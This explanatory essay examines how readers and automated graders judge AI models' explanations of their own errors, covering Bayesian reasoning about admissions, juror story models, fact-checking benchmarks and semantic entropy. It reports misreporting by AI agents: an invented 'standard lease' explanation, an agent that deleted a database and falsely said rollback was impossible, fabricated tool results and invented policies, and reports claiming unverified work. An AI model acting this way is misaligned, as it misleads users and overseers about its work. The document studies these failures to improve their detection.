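It is not irrational to give a speaker some credit for admitting an error. How much credit depends on who makes such admissions, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two types of model. Careful models make true external claims 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, and the reader thinks each type equally likely. Before any admission, the chance that a given claim is true is

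$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 77.5\%.$$

Now suppose that careful models admit their errors in 90% of cases and careless ones in 30%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which has just admitted an error is careful is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%,$$

and the chance that its next claim is true rises to $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 86.25\%$. The improvement comes entirely from the difference between the two admission rates:

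| Careful models admit | Careless models admit | Chance that the claim is true after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 86.25% |
| 90% | 85% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 74.0% |

If reliable and unreliable models admit their errors equally often, an admission should not change how much a reader trusts a model's other claims. Training models to admit faults makes this more likely, because it can lead an unreliable model to admit errors it otherwise would not have mentioned. OpenAI's confession-trained model, for example, still produced hallucinations but admitted nearly all of them. This reasoning would not apply if the training also made the model's claims more accurate.

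The case in the last row of the table can also occur. In Lee's study, the least accurate model also produced self-criticism for stereotyping most often. One model in one experiment doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that a model can readily produce self-criticism and still be inaccurate.

The example also leaves out the evidence from the error itself. The reader starts with even odds that the model is careful, but with the same figures, careless models make eight times as many false claims as careful ones (40% against 5%). After seeing one false claim, the reader should therefore put the chance that the model is careful at only one in nine, which lowers the chance that its next claim is true from 77.5% to 63.9%. An admission at the more favourable rates (90% against 30%) then raises it to 69.5%. The reader should trust the model more than if it had denied the error, but less than before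 the error came to light.

All of this assumes that carefulness is a single trait, but a model that is always careful with the documents in front of it may still be unreliable about everything else.

### A complete story

An explanation can also be convincing because it makes sense of everything the reader knows. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, argue that jurors turn the evidence into a story and base their verdict on the story more than on the individual pieces of evidence. A story is more acceptable if it has good coverage, meaning that it accounts for much of the evidence, and if it is coherent. Coherence has three components:

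- **Consistency:** the story contradicts neither itself nor the evidence that the juror believes.
- **Plausibility:** it fits what the juror knows about how the world usually works.
- **Completeness:** it has all the parts that a story should have, including causes and motives.

The standard lease does well on all of these measures. It explains the wrong figure, contradicts nothing in the conversation and resembles things that governments really do. It also supplies the missing cause. If the assistant had written "I don't know why I said thirty," its account would have been more accurate but less complete and, according to this theory, less convincing.

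Hastie and Pennington add that jurors become less confident when more than one coherent story is available. At a trial, the other side usually tries to supply a competing story. Simpson's lawyers offered at least four, including that a racist detective had planted blood and that the crime laboratory had contaminated its samples. The tenant hears only one explanation of the thirty-day figure and would have to think of any others herself.

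In one of the experiments behind the theory, mock jurors received the same evidence, but each side presented its case either in the order the events had happened or in the order the witnesses had originally testified. Jurors were most likely to convict when only the prosecution followed the order of events and least likely when only the defence did. They remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, so better recall doesn't explain the difference. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, a summary of this research, Hastie and Pennington conclude that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources. Someone who reads a model's explanation of its error in the same way could accept it because it is consistent and plausible, even though it has no source.

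The story may sway people less when they judge the evidence piece by piece. Pennington and Hastie found that their theory described jurors who gave a single judgement at the end, while jurors who gave one after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were keeping a running total. If readers of chatbot replies are similar, judging each sentence separately could help them even before they look anything up.

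Detail can also make an account easier to challenge. According to Hastie and Pennington, the prosecution in the Simpson trial committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies between different investigators' descriptions. The tenant could similarly check the year 2023 by searching for the ministry's announcement. But she only wants to know when to give notice, whereas a defence team has the time and incentive to look for such errors.

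### Added detail

Each detail that someone adds to a claim is another thing that could be false. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A),$$

because $A$ is true in every case where both are true. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 40% chance that a standard lease once set the notice period at thirty days. If so, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the ministry withdrew it in 2023. The chance that both are true is then only 10%.

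People often judge a combination of claims to be more probable than one of those claims alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, though it can't be more probable than the first.

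The mistake of judging a combination more likely than one of its parts was hard to eliminate. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the combination. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the combination as more likely. Practising physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone in an average of 91% of cases.

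A direct comparison between two options is not a perfect model of reading a chatbot's reply, because the reader sees only the detailed version. Tversky and Kahneman also tested this situation by giving some students the combination and others only its parts, along with the same five unrelated statements about Linda. The first group gave "bank teller and feminist" an average rank of 3.3, and the second gave "bank teller" an average rank of 4.3, where 1 was the most probable. The longer statement seemed more likely even to students who had not seen the shorter one on its own.

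The experiment may overstate how often people make this mistake. Some participants might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answers defensible. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the shorter option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the combination higher. However, people make the mistake much less often when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. The effect also requires a detail that fits the description, as feminism fits Linda's. Adding that she surfs might not have helped. An invented lease would need to fit the tenant's idea of how housing rules change, and models are good at producing such details.

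A detailed claim can be a sign that the speaker is well informed, even though each detail adds a chance of error. Someone who names a ministry and a year has usually read about the matter, because most people wouldn't bother to make up such specifics and would worry about getting caught. Detail is a much weaker sign of knowledge when the claim comes from a language model, because the model can produce a year just as easily without good grounds for it.

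Some older evidence suggests that storytelling could even have been a warning sign of hallucination. In *Confabulation* (2024), Sui and colleagues compared hallucinated and accurate texts in several widely used collections of model outputs. The hallucinated ones were more coherent and more like narratives, so a good story was a poor reason to believe a text in those collections. They presented this as a defence of hallucination, since people also use stories to make sense of things. The texts came from models that are now obsolete, and the comparison doesn't show whether readers believed them.

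### What a grader can see

Developers often use one language model to score another's answers because it is much cheaper than asking people. A grader that receives only the transcript has to use what it learned in training to judge any claim the transcript doesn't settle, such as the one about the old standard lease.

A grader that sees only the transcript can't check some claims, however capable it is. Suppose two agents on different platforms each delete a database and write the same message, including "This platform cannot restore deleted data." The claim is true on one platform and false on the other. If the transcripts are otherwise identical and don't identify the platform, the grader must treat both messages the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

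In general, let $p$ be the share of such indistinguishable claims that are true. The best accuracy a grader can achieve on them is

$$\max(p,\,1-p).$$

If 70% of the claims are true and a grader can't tell which, it will be right most often by accepting all of them. It will then be right 70% of the time but won't catch any false claims. Even a more intelligent grader would need more information to do better.

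A grader with good general knowledge might know that there never was a national standard lease, but it is much less likely to know whether one customer's data has a backup. It may also miss false claims about public facts if it was trained on text similar to that used for the model it is scoring, because the two may then have the same gaps and accept the same plausible inventions.

### Scoring candour

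A grader also needs instructions on what to reward, and a rubric meant to encourage honesty can favour the more elaborate apology. Suppose a developer awards one point for each of five criteria, and compares the tenant's reply with one that ends, "I don't know where the thirty-day figure came from." This rubric is invented, but its criteria are ordinary ones:

| Criterion | Reply that admits not knowing | Reply with the invented lease |
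|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the correct notice period | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how the error arose | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | 1, unless the grader detects the invention |
| Total | 4 | 5, or 4 if detected |

If the grader detects the invention with probability $c$, the reply that contains it scores $5-c$ on average. That beats the honest reply unless detection is certain. The fourth criterion causes the problem, because the grader can check that an explanation is present but not whether it is true. If the developer also gave that point for a plain statement of ignorance, the honest reply would score 5 and the invention would gain nothing.

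As described earlier, the graders in Yang and Jia's study of retractions and in OpenAI's confession training had similar limitations. Both designs are suited to measuring whether a model admits an error, but their scores can mislead someone who reads them as a measure of whether the whole reply is true.

A small blog study shows that a grader with a narrow criterion can accept false answers. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (2026), shubhamg asked Claude models about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test. The original grader was a simple program that checked whose name came first in the reply, Jerry's or his friend George's. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes told a user who had correctly named Jerry that the character was really Elaine or Kramer. The program marked 12 of 13 such replies as correct because they mentioned Jerry when saying he was the wrong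 answer.

shubhamg then had people or models read each reply in full. This fixed the main score, but the score still concerned who took the test. Claude Opus 5 often got that right while inventing a name for Jerry's girlfriend, including Celia, Gretchen and Gail. (Her name in the script is Cathy Tierney.) A reply could therefore pass with a false detail in it, much as the tenant's reply could pass because clause 14 really does say sixty days.

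Expressions of doubt can also mislead. In another reply, the model said it was "a bit fuzzy on the details" and then singled out one image it was confident about, but was wrong about it. A rubric that rewards models for acknowledging uncertainty might well give that reply credit. This study used small samples, and most of its evidence concerns one television episode, so it illustrates these failures but does not show how common they are.

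### How well models recognise a false claim

A grader that can't look anything up has to spot false claims using its own knowledge. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, tested how well nine models do this with scientific answers. They built the test as follows:

1. They collected highly rated questions and answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit.
2. A language model, Gemma 2 27B, made part of each answer false by negating a statement or replacing a technical term. In one answer about cell replication, for example, it replaced "your DNA" with "your RNA".
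3. Human annotators checked that the altered answer was coherent, relevant and false.

The result was 1,001 questions, each with an original answer and an altered one. According to an earlier version of *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), three people checked each altered answer and at least two had to approve it. Because most of each altered answer remained true, the task resembles finding the one false claim in a mostly accurate apology.

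The earlier version reports that even the best models reached only about 54% accuracy, which sounds little better than tossing a coin. But this figure is GPT-4o's average over five tasks, and only two of them have a chance level of 50%:

| Task | GPT-4o | Best of the nine models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a single answer contains a false claim | 67% | 71% (Gemma 3 27B) | 50% |
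| Choose the false answer from a pair | 60% | 71% (Gemma 3 12B) | 50% |
| Find the negated sentence | 66% | 69% (Llama 3.3 70B) | Depends on the number of sentences |
| Find the replaced term | 47% | 47% (GPT-4o) | Close to 0% |
| Restore the original term | 28% | 28% (GPT-4o) | Close to 0% |
| Average | 54% | 54% (GPT-4o) | No single level |

The models were therefore better than chance at recognising false answers, though not good enough to rely on. Wang and colleagues also conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one. Most of the support for this is a drop in F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. The accuracy results were more mixed, falling from 71% to 56% for Gemma 3 27B but rising from 65% to 71% for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

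Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting false answers and rejecting true ones. Judging one answer at a time, GPT-4o accepted about a third of the false answers and rejected about a third of the true ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 59% of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 10%, but largely because it rejected so many answers, including more than half of the true ones.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 apologies contain a false claim. A grader that performs as GPT-4o did here would flag about 66 of them and about 290 of the other 900, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. It would also pass about 34 apologies that contain false claims.

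A grader can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong attempts by models to find a replaced term. In 61% of them, the model picked something unrelated to the real error, often a prominent scientific phrase, and about 91% didn't overlap with the altered text. If a grader rejected the tenant's reply because it flagged clause 14 as doubtful, its verdict would be right, but a developer who acted on that reason would remove the true claim and keep the false one.

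Giving the models worked examples and asking them to reason step by step generally didn't help. Gemma 3 27B's score for judging single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when it was given both. But all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the test didn't include models trained to reason at length. Some items may also be ambiguous, since pairs of human annotators reached the same verdict only about 73% of the time on a sample of 100 altered answers.

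Current models probably know more science and would do better on this test. Knowing more should also help them spot invented laws and other false claims about public facts, but it won't help them determine whether a particular company kept a backup of its database.

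## Checking the claims against records and outside sources

Claim-level checking gives a grader that would otherwise see only the transcript other evidence to consult, such as a web page, a document or a log. It splits an answer into single statements and tests each one against that evidence.

### How claim-level checking works

Applied to the tenant's answer about her lease, the method has five steps:

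1. Split the answer into single statements. The assistant's last sentence contains at least three: that a national standard lease existed, that it set the notice period at thirty days, and that the housing ministry withdrew it in 2023.
2. Make each statement self-contained. "The ministry withdrew it in 2023" is useless as a search query until the checker replaces "it" with the name of the lease and adds the country, which the tenant may never have mentioned.
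3. Decide which statements anyone can check. The assistant's remark that it gave the most common figure instead of reading the clause properly has no source to consult, so it drops out.
4. Fetch evidence for the rest. For clause 14 this is the lease itself, and for the ministry's decision it is a web search.
5. Give each statement a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

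The last step is difficult when a claim is about something that never existed. A government is unlikely to state that it never had a standard lease, so a search will probably find nothing relevant, and the verdict will be "not enough information". Many systems merge this verdict with "refuted" and call both "unsupported". These systems will flag the invented lease, but also true but obscure statements.

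*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two systems. FActScore (2023) measures the share of an answer's statements that a trusted source supports. SAFE (2024) uses a language model to split the answer into claims and web searches to check them. SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim: two to make it self-contained and judge its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run them and one for the verdict.

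Splitting text into separate claims can introduce errors. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that change their meaning when a model cuts them out of a sentence, or that lose the context a checker needs. Studies disagree on whether splitting improves fact-checking. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only if each part gets its own evidence and a reliable verdict. In the tenant's case, clause 14 supports the sixty-day period but gives no evidence of where the thirty-day figure came from. A checker that used the lease to judge the whole explanation could easily accept both claims.

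### Accuracy and cost

Zheng and colleagues compared six checking systems, including their own, with models that judged claims from memory. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, which contains 6,954 human-labelled claims from long answers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a system can't do well by accepting every claim.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
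|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B from memory | 0 | 54.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (trained from Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer groups related claims, searches only when its confidence in a group is low, and keeps short notes on what it finds so it can reuse them for later claims. It had the best overall score and used about a fifth as many searches as the system with the next fewest, but it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. On a second benchmark, it accepted 42% of unsupported claims, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had done nearly as well as EAVer on the first benchmark from memory, accepted 69%. Most of the older systems ran on GPT-4.1, so a newer model would probably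 improve them.

EAVer's confidence did not consistently track its accuracy. It judged 85% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 67% of the medium ones and 80% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are often deceptively familiar, which leads to broad searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation a year later. An "old national standard lease" might well cause the same problem, because many places have had something similar.

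Giving a model more evidence doesn't necessarily help it check claims. In one version of ElementCheck, GPT-4o mini judged each sentence using ten search snippets and caught 16% of the unsupported ones. With twenty snippets it caught 11%, and with passages from full web pages 9%. Adding a second search on the doubtful parts of a sentence raised the figure for ten snippets to 52%. The complete system caught 80% when it ran on GPT-5.1, but it also rejected a third of the supported sentences. On answers that averaged 465 words, the complete system made about 26 model calls and 21 searches with GPT-4o mini, compared with 125 and 94 for SAFE. Wang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that checking single sentences only partly deals with broader causal claims, which is a drawback for checking explanations of how an error arose.

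A system can also have the right evidence and still get the verdict wrong. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion parameters small collections of passages that made the evidence easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and in 33 of those cases it had all the evidence it needed. The model declined to decide in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, automatic rules meant to catch unjustified verdicts overturned its decision. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

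Evidence is harder to find in realistic collections. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full sources, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the passages that systems had retrieved with ones that human annotators had chosen. Poor evidence could be worse than none, since language models checking climate claims from social media became less accurate when they received retrieved passages.

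### One score for the whole answer

Imagine that an agent's account of a deletion contains twelve statements. Eleven are true, such as which command it ran, when, and which instruction it broke. The twelfth, that the data has no backup, is false. The precision of the account is

$$\frac{11}{12} \approx 92\%,$$

which looks excellent, but the user may give up on the data because of the one false statement. If the agent adds another twelve true details, the score rises to 96% and the user is no better off.

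Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this problem. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and then rewrite each answer so that the most important piece of information was wrong. In one case, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, while the rest of the paragraph stayed the same. They also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. On questions with a single correct answer, the scores changed as follows:

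| Measure | Original answer | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |

The ordinary score barely changed. The last measure caught most of the damaged answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those may have contained real errors, but when one failed claim is enough to flag an answer, the checker's own mistakes also add up. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an account with eleven true claims has a $1-0.95^{11}$, or 43%, chance of at least one false alarm.

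Incident reports have a similar weakness. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could explain failures in cloud services from short reports. Such explanations often have the form "[symptom] due to [cause]". The models tended to repeat the symptom, which was usually already in the report, and get the cause wrong. In one case, a model correctly identified a problem with file uploads but blamed a generic backend fault, when the cause was a changed setting in a load balancer (a system that distributes traffic between servers). Scores based on word overlap could still be high, because half of the explanation was right.

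Claims can be weighted by importance, but the weights depend on what the claims are important for. Wanner and colleagues used importance to the question. This suits the tenant, who asked about her notice period and doesn't much need the history of the thirty-day figure. It works less well for Lemkin, who had asked whether the agent deleted his database. The claim about rollback would have counted as a side issue, although his next decision depended on it.

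Other schemes have the same limitation. *MAD-Fact* (2025) compares claims with reference answers from several models and gives more weight to those that appear in more of the answers. An invented lease would appear in few, if any. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts an answer should contain by relevance and salience, which helps to find omissions. Nobody seems to have tested weights based on what the user will do next. Wanner and colleagues leave the source of the weights an open question.

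### Where the evidence lies

Apart from CloudIR-Bench, the benchmarks above consist mostly of public claims, such as biographical or scientific facts. The false claims in an agent's apology are often about a particular computer system, so checking them requires different evidence.

| Claim about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A public fact | The ministry withdrew a standard lease in 2023 | A search of official records |
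| A particular system | This database cannot be restored | The system's documentation, its logs or a harmless trial |
| Something nobody recorded | The server was overloaded when the command ran, though nobody was monitoring it | Nothing that still exists |

Web search can't settle claims about a particular system because its current state isn't on the web. A search can show that a hosting company offers backups, but not whether this customer's plan includes them, whether someone switched them off last month, or whether the latest one finished. The Replit agent's claim could be partly checked against a public source, since the company's guide described rollback. But the guide couldn't show whether this particular database could be restored, which was settled only when the recovery succeeded.

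Documentation is also incomplete evidence. Railway's page on backups warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, yet the company recovered PocketOS's data. Documentation describes how a system should behave, a log records some of what it did, and a trial shows what works now. The trial must be harmless, but an agent can list the available backups or restore one into a separate copy without further risk to the live data.

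*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) gives a simple procedure for checking claims about logs. It classifies reasoning failures in models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, and one category is fabricated evidence. For every alert or measurement that a model cites, the annotator scans the records up to three times for an entry with a matching component, measurement and time. If there is none, the annotator counts the citation as fabricated. This check requires only the records and no outside knowledge. It would not have caught the false claim in the Mythos 5 release incident, which connected a real alert to a change that came after it.

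The wording of a record also matters. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept software tools' results the same but varied how the output described them. With clear wording, agents made far fewer unsupported claims about how much a tool had covered, whether its results were complete and how certain they were, though claims about where information came from changed little. Models acting as verifiers also rejected false answers they had previously accepted. If a tool searches one region and reports "no backups found", both the agent and its checker may conclude that there are no backups anywhere.

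Someone other than the agent should also keep the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's commands in files the agent can read but not change, then compares the logs with the agent's own account. The comparison can detect, for instance, an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it queried Ashburn. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about an agent is checkable only if it specifies its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them.

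When nobody recorded the fact, the only supported answer is that it is unknown. A checker should not count a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the claim.

### A detector trained on types of error

A different approach is to train a model to recognise false statements directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained models on about 90,000 examples, most of which contained an error that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose. Given a task and an answer, the detector names the type of error, marks the words and suggests a correction. It distinguishes 11 types. Seven of them are visible in the text itself, such as contradicting a source document or ignoring an instruction. The other four depend on facts outside it, and for these Xu and colleagues also tried adding a passage from Wikipedia:

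| Error type | Meaning | F1 alone | F1 with a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | A single fact is wrong | 36 | 38 |
| Factual inference error | Facts are confused or misinterpreted, such as cause and effect | 27 | 52 |
| Fabricated entity | The thing does not exist | 81 | 98 |
| Fictional attribution | An unverifiable claim about a real thing | 70 | 88 |

The 14-billion-parameter version could tell whether an answer contained any error 89% of the time overall, but it often labelled plain factual mistakes as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its limited background knowledge. Without help, it found only 17% of the factual inference errors.

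The standard lease is a fabricated entity, and the detector's test results for this type look encouraging, but they come from only 74 examples, which GPT-4o had been told to invent. A model's unplanned inventions may be harder to spot, especially if they resemble things that exist in other countries. The detector also marks only one error per text, so an apology with several claims would need to be split first.

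The categories are hard to apply to claims about a private system. One of them, fictional attribution, covers claims about real things that reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. Someone without access to the system would have to put "this server keeps no backups" in that category whether or not it is true, because public sources like Wikipedia don't cover the server.

### Reports that carry their evidence

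A developer could require the agent to attach evidence to each claim, or to run a check before making it, rather than wait to check the finished report. No study seems to have tested either requirement on a model's account of its own failure. Experiments on related tasks have had mixed results.

The most encouraging study is *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 1,024 test items required a model to look something up in an organisation's internal system, using a tool that returned nothing usable. With typical instructions, 14.1% of replies either stated a value that the tool hadn't supplied or declined to answer by citing an invented policy or limitation. These invented limitations are much like the Replit agent's claim that rollback wouldn't work. The rate fell to 0.87% when the instructions included one more sentence, which required the model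 to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. Of 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Perhaps the added sentence works because the model has to write "failed" before it can begin a sentence that needs a value. An agent's apology could likewise start its section on recovery with a line stating whether the agent has checked for backups.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted runs in which a coding agent marked its work as verified without a relevant check after its last change. The study's intervention reduced these from 13 to 5 out of 510 in the first phase. But over complete runs, including resumed work, they rose from 22 to 32, an increase that could be due to chance.

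Evidence can also be real but too weak to support the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The paper recommends that reports state what an action establishes, so a better report would have described only the simulated test. By the same standard, the Replit agent could have written that it had no documentation on rollback and hadn't tried to restore anything.

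Some evidence suggests that reports admitting failure need less checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the true rate of contradictions among such admissions could still be as high as 16%. The comparison would also have missed false claims about anything the records didn't cover.

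*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, while reviewing the paper as its author wrote it, presented accurate tables and three unsupported claims about the paper's design in the same confident tone. The model later admitted, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The paper argues for attaching evidence to individual statements, because the accurate tables made everything around them seem more credible.

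*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a way to check an agent's claims against records automatically. The software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call and extracts facts such as counts and dates. If the agent claims that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. A claim with no receipt would also be easy to spot, although a receipt can't show that the agent used the right tool.

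The checker can also ignore the agent's account altogether. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate agent inspects the finished work with access to the task and the machine, but not to the first agent's messages, so a persuasive apology can't influence it. To check a claim about recovery, such an agent could look for backups. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent specifies what would prove its plan wrong and looks for that before changing anything. The paper applies this method to actions, not statements, but an agent about to write that data is unrecoverable could likewise search for a backup first.

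### Choosing what to check first

Checking every claim in a single apology with seven or eight claims should be manageable, since EAVer uses about three searches for a long answer. Checking everything is harder for a company with millions of conversations, or when a check requires an engineer with access to a live system.

The following rule for setting priorities is reasoning and not a research finding. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is false, $L$ the loss if the user relies on it and it is false, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the falsehood, and $k$ the cost of the check. Start with the claims for which

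$$\frac{p \, d \, L}{k}$$

is largest, and stop when it falls below 1, with $L$ and $k$ in the same units. The figures below are invented, assume that a check always works ($d=1$) and measure its cost in minutes:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Loss if relied on | Minutes to check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deleted data cannot be restored | 20% | $50,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
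| Clause 14 requires sixty days | 5% | $1,000 | 1 | $50 |
| The thirty-day figure comes from an old standard lease | 50% | $10 | 15 | $0.33 |

The claim most likely to be false comes last because the tenant loses little by believing it, unless she plans to argue with her landlord based on the old lease.

Users rarely have such figures, and a confident tone is a poor basis for estimating $p$. As a rougher test, they can ask which claim would change their next step if it were false. Claims that something is impossible, lost or not worth trying deserve particular attention because they discourage the user from checking, as the Replit agent's claim about rollback did. If a claim concerns something nobody recorded, $d$ is zero and checking is pointless, so the user is better off choosing a next step that doesn't depend on it.

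## Detecting the false claim from the model's own signals

The rule for choosing which claim to check first requires an estimate of $p$, the chance that a claim is false. Researchers have tried to get this estimate from the model itself, without running a search or consulting a log. Some methods compare the model's answers to the same question asked repeatedly. Others examine the network's internal activity while it writes.

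### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question again can reveal that an answer was a guess, because a model that gives 2023 a probability of only 20% will usually name another year the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure based on this idea:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with some randomness in its choice of words.
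2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the meanings:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. In the simplest version, it is the share of answers in group $c$, so the method works with any chatbot that returns text.

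Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the housing ministry withdrew the old standard lease. If the answers name five different years, with two answers for each, the entropy is

$$-5 \times 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 1.61$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If nine answers name 2023 and one names 2021, it is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.33.$$

Complete agreement gives 0, and ten different answers give 2.30. A developer would choose a threshold and treat answers above it as unreliable.

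Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. The models tested are now obsolete. Semantic entropy can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave a launch date as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

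A reply with several claims takes more work, because each claim needs its own score. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. They then scored each claim using three new answers to each of its questions. The wording of these questions would matter a lot for the tenant's reply. "In which year did the ministry withdraw the standard lease?" presupposes that the lease existed, so the entropy would measure doubt about the year, not about whether there was such a lease.

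### When the context already contains the story

Agreement between answers is weak evidence if they all copied the same source, even when the entropy is as low as 0.33. The tenant's conversation already contains the sentence saying that the ministry withdrew the lease in 2023, so if someone asks for the year there, the model can repeat it from the context. Nine out of ten answers might then agree on that year, even if answers in a fresh conversation would have been split evenly among five years. The apology would have lowered the entropy from 1.61 to 0.33 without adding any evidence about the year.

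Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested something close to this. They used 3,000 questions and three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and collected 15 answers to each question under three conditions: with no supporting passage, with a correct one, and with one that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead. With the misleading passages, almost none of the answers to a large group of questions were correct. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B was given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, and it then named him as the US president.

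They also looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. They measured uncertainty at each token as

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)},$$

where $a_k$ are the model's raw scores for its $K$ most likely next tokens, so high scores mean low uncertainty. One might expect a passage that contradicts what a model has learned to make it less certain. Instead, the uncertainty stayed low, and in some models it fell. (This result concerns the tokens where each model was most certain, so it could miss doubt elsewhere in the answer.)

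This does not directly test the lease example. Zhou and colleagues counted correct answers and did not calculate semantic entropy, so 15 wrong answers could in principle all differ from one another. They also supplied the falsehood themselves, whereas the assistant would be reading its own. For questions with passages, their prompt told the models to use only the sources provided, so some of the errors may reflect obedience to that instruction more than belief in the sources. Still, the results make it likely that a false story in the context can make sampled answers agree. A direct test would calculate the entropy for the same claim with and without the apology in the context.

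### Errors that persist

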